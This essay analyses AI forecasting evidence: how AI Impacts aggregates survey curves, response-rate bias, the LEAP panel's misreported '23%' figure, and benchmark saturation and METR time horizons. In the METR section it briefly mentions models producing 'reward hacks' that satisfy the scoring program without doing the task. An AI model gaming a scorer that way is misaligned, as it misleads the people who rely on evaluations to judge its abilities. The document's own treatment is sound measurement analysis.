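I chose the points so that simple gamma curves pass through them. A's probability after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/10), and B's is 1 − 2^(−t/100). A reaches 50% after 10 years and B after 100, so the midpoint of their 50% answers is 55 years. But the average of their curves reaches 50% after only 26 years, when A's is at about 83.5% and B's at 16.5%.

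This happens because A's probability is already close to 100% and can barely rise further, while B's has barely begun to rise. A's probability raises the average early, and B's low probability then holds it down for two centuries. If we add a third invented respondent, C, who gives 50% after 50 years on the same kind of curve, the median time at which the three respondents reach 50% is 50 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 34 years.

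The average can also be later than the median. If three people answer 10 years, 20 years and "never", the median is 20 years. The averaged curve reaches 50% only when the first two people's probabilities average 75%, which takes about 29 years with curves of this kind.

Some respondents do answer "never", and in 2023 the organisers replaced that answer with 100 million years. This hardly affects an average of probabilities, since those respondents' curves stay near zero in any year of interest, but it makes an average of years useless. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years.

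Respondents are divided about full automation of labor (FAOL). For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster who put its probability near 0% and another who put it near 100%. When he reran the original method, the averaged curve reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (the published figure is 2116) and 80% in 2843. The last date reflects a minority who think FAOL will take many centuries, if it ever comes. Few respondents can have expected FAOL around 2116, and that date mostly reflects how many people were in each cluster.

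Adamczewski prefers the median probability for each year. The result rises later than the averaged curve and then more steeply, because optimists no longer raise the early years and sceptics no longer hold down the late ones. He rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low", because a plain average barely changes when a forecast is 0.1% instead of 1%, while the median depends only on the order of the forecasts. Averaging the logarithms of the odds does reflect such differences. For forecasts of 1% and 10% it gives about 3.2%, and for 0.1% and 10% it gives about 1%, while the plain average stays near 5% both times. The log-odds method fails here because so many respondents' curves are at practically 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such curve pulls the whole result to that extreme.

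The choice of gamma curves matters less. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers exactly, and it sometimes misses one badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds from nine to one to several thousand to one. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points and found almost no change in the combined result.

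The published charts also have a shaded band around the curve, and the band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average, which depends mostly on the number of respondents, so a narrower band does not mean that researchers agree more. A band that covered 95% of the individual curves would fill nearly the whole chart. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

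### Who did not answer

The response rate has fallen in every round, to about one in ten by December 2024. Grace answered several criticisms of the series in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which appeared in October 2025 and therefore relies on the 2023 survey. She cites an older analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

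This shows that a 10% response rate is normal, but not that the respondents are representative. The organisers have done more than most to avoid a skewed sample. They vaguely described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to reply. In 2023 the organisers tested a $50 reward on a small group, found that many more people responded, and then offered it to everyone. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Only 7.6% reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

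The organisers also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date slightly earlier. Most of the other checks in the FAQ concern the survey's questions about human extinction, so they offer more reassurance about those answers than about the dates.

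In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, which cut the number of respondents in the analysis by 23%, from 2,052 to 1,580. In the earlier FAQ, Grace had criticised the rival survey for apparently excluding 20% of its completed answers. The reasons may differ, and it is sensible to remove people who were invited by mistake. But the 10% rate includes those people, and the rate among the intended researchers may be higher or lower.

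The sample probably includes too few staff from the companies that build the most capable models, a caveat Portfolio attributes to the organisers. These companies now publish less at the six venues, so fewer of their researchers are invited. The FAQ doesn't address this. Their underrepresentation probably makes the forecast later, judging from interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI.

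Twenty-five interviews about explosive growth don't show how many years to subtract from an HLMI date. It is also not obvious that company staff forecast better than university researchers. They see unreleased models that university researchers don't, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job building it, and many own shares in the companies they work for. Since every respondent counts equally, adding a few hundred company staff would change the results of a survey this size only modestly, so the survey mainly lacks their knowledge.

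Like everyone else who forecasts AGI, the respondents have no record of success at it. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly. They add that averages of many rough guesses can be accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. Averaging works when errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by a wording that shifts a whole group's answers by 17 years. In the FAQ, Grace defends the survey more modestly. Governments have to act on some guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She calls the results "rough estimates". The nearer forecasts have a mixed record.

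Finally, the newest results came out 21 months after the survey, which respondents answered in December 2024, before OpenAI had released GPT-5. Grace wrote in the FAQ that such results are much more interesting sooner than later, so her team released the 2023 results more than a year before the journal did. According to the FAQ in October 2025, the 2024 results were coming "soon", but they took almost another year.

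The delay matters because researchers' forecasts had been changing quickly. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. If the trend continued at that rate, researchers in September 2026 would have said about 2035. It may not have, but forecasts on the website Metaculus also moved earlier. Its users' median date for general AI, by the site's own definition, was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

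## What do panels that are asked again and again add?

Unlike AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly. It has questioned its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. The panel's experts expect large effects from AI, but later than the heads of AI companies do. The first report's best-known figure for that difference, a "23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030, was a mistake because the organisers had not asked for a probability.

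### Who sits on the panel

The organisers wanted the people governments would be most likely to consult. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions as the experts. Superforecasters are people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts, and most of these earned the title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The organisers weight the public's answers to match the population, but most of these people had already taken part in the institute's projects and were unusually engaged. As outcomes become known, the organisers can compare the groups to check whether knowing about AI helps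 people forecast it.

Each wave has five or six questions, with background figures and a rule for deciding the answer. For a quantity such as a test score, panellists usually give three numbers: a middle estimate, a low value that they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. They also give their reasons in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

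Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasts can win prizes. The organisers calculate the prizes with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance. Their expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 if they say 90%.

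Of the 4,013 experts on the organisers' invitation lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. On the industry list, 57 of 1,640 (3.5%) did. Other panellists joined in other ways, such as through recommendations from invited experts. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the original invitees but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

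Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the answers, and their main results hardly changed. That is more reassuring about effective altruists, many of whom answered, than about laboratory staff, because weighting multiplies the views of the few staff who joined and cannot recover the views of those who declined. The same problem affects the finding that the four kinds of expert make similar forecasts. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel could easily miss a difference between those companies and everyone else.

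### What the experts expect

In the first three waves, the median expert expected that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours and AI would use 7% of the country's electricity. The public's median forecast for working hours was 10%. The experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Mathematicians had solved one of these seven problems.

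Experts disagree widely around the medians. On the Millennium problems, a quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Where panellists gave ranges, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total spread came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's doubt about their own forecast. About half of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if the whole panel agreed on a middle estimate.

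The background figures that panellists are given can also influence their forecasts. The organisers told panellists that AI assisted with 2% of working hours, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% was nine times the first figure but only about four times the second. Anyone who made a forecast by multiplying the background figure would have given a much higher one if they had seen the later figure.

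By spring 2026 the three groups disagreed most about how soon AI would complete long software tasks. Asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). So the experts did not always expect the fastest progress.

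### An 80% chance, and then 2050

In the same wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they would expect this, if it happened at all. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

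The definition of AGI was demanding. A commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten colleagues by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it could cost at most five times as much as human labour. A system that outperformed lawyers, programmers and accountants but not air-traffic controllers would not count. (A footnote to the institute's summary describes the threshold differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

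This milestone is easier than the AI Impacts surveys' high-level machine intelligence in some ways, because it leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of tasks and accepts a higher cost. It is harder in another way, because it compares AI with very good professionals. Yet the panel's date is 2050, eight years later than the 2042 that AI Impacts found in December 2024. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people more cautious, as it seems to in the AI Impacts surveys. Another possible reason is that more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy researchers, while the AI Impacts respondents are AI researchers.

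A panellist who gave the median answer to every part would put the chance of AGI this century at 80%. If AGI does arrive this century, they would give a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. "Experts expect AGI in 2050" is a wrong summary of these answers, because the 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
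|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |

This panellist sees less than a 50% chance that the panel will have recognised AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

Even 2057 is only an illustration, because the medians may come from different people. A conditional median can also mix very different beliefs. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance, but thought it would have to come by 2035 if it came at all, would add an early date to the list. A reader who saw only the dates would wrongly think this person expected AGI soon.

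### How a panel can settle its own questions

Many LEAP questions have an answer that anyone can look up later, such as a benchmark score or an official statistic. Others, such as whether AGI exists or how fast AI has progressed overall, are matters of judgement, and for these the organisers use the panel's own later opinion as the answer. In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and forecast what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. At the end of 2030 the organisers will ask the panel to choose. If 40% choose "rapid", a panellist who forecast 35% for it will score better than one who forecast 10%.

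Having a later panel judge the outcome gives forecasters a reason to take a vague question seriously, because their answers will be scored. A large panel may also judge the state of AI better than any one referee. But panellists then have to forecast the later panel's opinion as well as AI itself. If they expect the panel of 2030 to be easily impressed, they should raise their forecast for "rapid", whatever they think AI will be able to do.

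The method suits some questions better than others. In the second wave, the organisers asked what percentage of the experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that particular weaknesses were serious limitations of AI. A percentage is a natural answer there because the question is about the spread of opinion. The method suits the AGI question far less well. The majority rule makes that question precise, but its deadline is 2100, and the institute has committed itself to at least three years of surveys. Few of today's panellists could collect a prize at the end of the century, so the prize can hardly motivate anyone to answer well.

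### The 23% that was not a probability

In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write literature reviews on almost any topic and handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. On average, the experts forecast that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 and 28% the slow one, leaving 49% for the moderate one.

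The November 2025 report presented these percentages as probabilities, with a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to this on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard compared the figure to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning, not a 55% chance.

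Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, soon agreed to add that panellists would choose the *best-matching* scenario, but at first defended calling the results probabilities. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then took up the argument. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), points out, the report had confused three questions:

1. How likely is rapid progress by 2030?
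2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
3. What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The organisers had asked the third question, but a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the answers as if they were to the first.

A simplified version of titotal's example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a panellist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed. The panellist would answer 23% to the first question and also to the second, since "rapid" would come top only if progress was rapid. For the third, the best answer under squared-error scoring, which LEAP uses, is the average over both futures, weighted by their probabilities: 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%. If the organisers had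 scored forecasts by the plain distance from the result, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely future.

By 2 December the institute had corrected the report. The new sentence says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This accurately describes the question, but it leaves open how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. Running the calculation backwards gives very different probabilities for the same forecast of 23%:

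| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The original sentence would therefore have been right if everyone had expected the 2030 panel to be unanimous and correct, but nobody asked them whether they expected that.

Some panellists may also have answered the wrong question, which no correction can fix. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, admitted on the forum that he had misunderstood the question, and titotal thinks it unlikely that he was the only one. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. If some people gave probabilities and others gave shares of the panel, the average of 23% mixes the two.

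Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too fast to be the slowest option. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, and panellists who expected less progress had nothing slower to choose. Defenders of the survey replied that these panellists could still choose "slow" as the best match, and Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by 2030 well below one in a thousand, which now looks far too low, at least for software. In May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that a new Anthropic model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

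But even if the slow scenario was a reasonable minimum, the options could have influenced the answers. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. Murphy thought this problem was particular to tiny probabilities, but finding out how much the three scenarios mattered would require giving some panellists a different set.

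The error affected one of 18 questions in the report. Ezra Karger, who helps run the panel, told titotal that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings and that the error did not affect them much. That is a fair defence of the report, but the 23% figure came closest to what most readers wanted to know.

In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, panellists made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecast of annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 as 1.65 million if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. For American life expectancy in 2100, the figures are 85 and 95 years. To combine each pair into one overall forecast, a reader needs the probability of each scenario, and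 can't get it from the first wave's answers.

### The panel against the company leaders

Most readers encountered the 23% figure as a judgment on Silicon Valley's predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, then reported that experts gave the leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The mistake about probability came from the institute's own wording, which the article followed. The comparison was also flawed because the leaders had not all made the same prediction. Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term. The scenarios described the end of 2030, so someone who thought the rapid scenario fairly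 likely by then could still have dismissed Amodei's date.

The article did include a reason to doubt the experts, an earlier study by the same institute which found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress.

The 2026 AGI question is better evidence that the panel and company leaders disagree. The panel's median answers put the chance of AGI at about 20% by 2039, and so lower by 2030. Part of the difference may still come from how AGI is defined, since a company leader can announce AGI without checking every non-physical occupation.

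The short summary that journalists are more likely to read can also present a panel's results differently from the full report. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's post on the fifth wave made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting, while the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment supplied the panel's superforecasters, so it has a stake in this dispute.

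### Changes of mind, and what it costs to see them

The organisers repeated a question for the first time in the eighth wave. Both times, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards, a "technology of the decade", at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters, while the public's ratings hardly changed.

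Because the same people answered, even a shift as small as 0.2 cannot come from a change of respondents. Some individual forecasts changed much more than the average, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a full level and 11% lowering theirs by as much. Some of this may be noise, since people can answer the same question differently after nine months without having changed their minds. Repeating a question after a few weeks would show how large that effect is.

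Repeated panels can also publish faster. The institute published the results of the eighth wave in June 2026, about a month after the survey closed, whereas AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its 2024 survey. Even a month can change what experts know. When the eighth wave opened, the longest software tasks that any model could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a measurement of about three hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so panellists who answered in the last few days could have seen it, but those who answered first could not.

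Repeated panels have smaller samples and cost more than one-off surveys. If all 339 experts completed every wave, their basic pay would come to $678,000 a year. Paying AI Impacts' $50 reward to all 2,778 respondents would have been a one-time cost of about $139,000. People also drop out. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though only by 4% between the second and third. Of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters who completed at least one of the first three waves, 264 answered both the first and the eighth. If those who left were busier, more sceptical or closer to the leading companies than those who stayed, the panel's opinion could shift without anyone changing their mind.

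Repeated surveys can also change the people who take them. The organisers publish the results, so panellists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's, and some will probably move towards the middle. This improves their forecasts if the middle is right, but it leaves the panel with fewer independent opinions than members. The risk of losing independence is greatest for questions that the panel's own later answers will settle, because a member who knows what the others think now can predict those answers without learning anything about AI.

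## What do measurements of AI systems show, and why do results at work lag behind them?

Many forecasts start from a test score. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, see the current result before they predict the next one. AI has improved very fast on tests that a computer can mark, and by November 2026 the best models could finish some software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their models succeed at tasks from their own employees. Those results are much weaker than the results on computer-marked tests, and people who study them disagree about whether the difference will last.

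### Stanford's yearly compilation

The technical chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), mostly covers 2025, when models improved quickly but unevenly. The best models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. Agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, rose from about 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, bringing them within six points of human performance.

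AI performance also varies widely between tasks. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, was right only 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in a software simulation but only 12% of real household tasks. According to the United Nations University's summary of the index's science chapter in *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, the best agents score about half as well as people with doctorates on complex research tasks, and leading models get about 17% of real bioinformatics analyses right.

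Some of the index's numbers are easy to misread. Its chart comparing AI with people rescales every score so that 100% means "as good as the human baseline". The chapter reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. But it also gives raw scores of about 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 77% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The "close to 100%" is therefore presumably rescaled, and models that reached it still failed almost a quarter of the problems.

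### How a benchmark wears out

Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months, as models score close to the maximum. Scores on a saturated test no longer separate the best models, and they can't show whether progress has slowed, because they would level off even if the models were still improving.

Test questions also leak into training data, and a model's score then partly measures memory. In 2025, critics accused Meta of training its Llama 4 model on test questions and of tuning special versions of it for a public leaderboard, though Meta disputed the claims. Outsiders usually can't check such accusations, because the developers of the most capable models disclose the least about them.

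Some test questions are also faulty. The index reports error rates of up to 42%, the highest being for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. That figure may not be the error rate for the whole test. The underlying study used a statistical method to pick out suspicious questions for experts to review, and the axis of the index's chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty questions among the 50 a method ranks as most suspicious. If it means that here, the error rate for the whole test could be far lower than 42%.

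SWE-bench Verified, which the index used as its example of accelerating progress, is the clearest case of a worn-out benchmark. A model has to repair a known fault in real software, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 of its 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so an excellent engineer who had never seen the tests might score no more than about 84%.

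The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so the two errors can hide each other. When a test rejects correct repairs, a model may pass it because it remembers the particular repair the test expects, so above a certain point a higher score is a reason for suspicion. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. OpenAI competes on this test, so it helps that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, rated it "Flawed" in September.

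### How METR measures a time horizon

Even from a sound score of 70%, a reader can learn little about what the model could do in an office. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring tasks by the time a skilled person needs, a unit people already understand. METR's companion post of the same title (2025) explains that the organisation had noticed agents failing more because they could not string many steps together than because they lacked knowledge. On that view, the length of a task is a good guide to its difficulty.

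METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another four hours, the length is two hours, not two and a half.
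2. The model attempts each task six times, inside software that gives it tools. Reviewers look for "reward hacks", attempts in which the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the job.
3. A computer fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. It gives the model's chance of success at every task length, high for short tasks and low for long ones.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter.

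GPT-5 makes a good example. On the suite of tasks that METR used in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded at the time. A logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of time has only two adjustable numbers, so these two crossings fix the rest of it. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

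p / (1 − p) = (137 / t)^0.815

The formula gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task, 66% for a one-hour task and 26% for an eight-hour task. The chance would reach 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could spoil the estimate.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was erratic on the rest. An employer can't use the horizon to predict which tasks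 will fall into which group.

METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has had more influence than any other measurement of AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway progress, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. People post the chart on social media to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. Philip Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that it is also a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. The chart and the report are therefore not independent evidence of the pace of progress.

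### Why the longest horizons are the least reliable

A model's estimated time horizon depends on the tasks in the suite. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, after dropping some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

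The table gives values from the enlarged suite, each with the range METR considers plausible. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Plausible range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
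| o3 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised the values of recent models by up to a quarter, so some of these figures are probably too high. The growth is far too large for that error to matter much. A bigger problem is the range for Claude Opus 4.6, from less than a working day to more than a working week.

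The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. The best models also succeeded at most of the tasks, even the long ones, so the task length at which the fitted curve falls to 50% success was near or beyond the longest tasks, where the curve is an extrapolation. Suppose a model solves 85% of one-hour tasks and 65% of sixteen-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those points crosses 50% at about 75 hours. If the model solved 60% of the sixteen-hour tasks instead, a difference of one task in twenty, the curve would cross 50% at about 37 hours.

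On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a value of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

In November METR published a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The news site The Information reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from a second-hand account, Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold each year. News reports of the update also said that the original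 chart had shown a doubling every four months. It had shown one every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year, so the reports made the acceleration look much smaller than it was.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one.

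METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, and said it was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano disagree, and find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The public can't settle the question because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential material to cut most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic said the data could have helped competitors. METR also needs the company's cooperation to do such work, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this makes critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic.

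METR itself warned that the index might overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any comparison with that period look more favorable. METR gave little weight to informal polls on the company's messaging system, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It noted that people had put little effort into answering, and that a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

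### Naam's comparison with real work

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

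The index helps to estimate horizons that METR hasn't measured. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Ramez Naam reports that among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a gain of about five points on the index. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and if it rises 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. This agrees well with METR's latest rate, which is expected because the rule comes from METR's data.

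Gregory Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI has even steps. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from 150 to 155 points on an index is the same improvement as going from 140 to 145. Time horizons have the same problem, since going from one hour to two may be much harder or much easier than going from 20 to 40. It is therefore hard to tell from the shape of a curve alone whether AI progress is speeding up.

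Naam himself complained in November that the benchmark figures don't match what happens in offices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released data on how often their agents succeed at tasks from their own staff. He used these data to calculate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The estimates from Epoch's index were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than a hundred. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied.

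Whether the gap grows matters more than how large it is. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half. If the gap stays constant, real work would therefore reach the benchmarks' present level in the first half of 2028. If it keeps widening, benchmark trends become less and less useful for predicting what happens at work.

OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The last two rows of the table come from a METR-style curve drawn through the middle of each time range.

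| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
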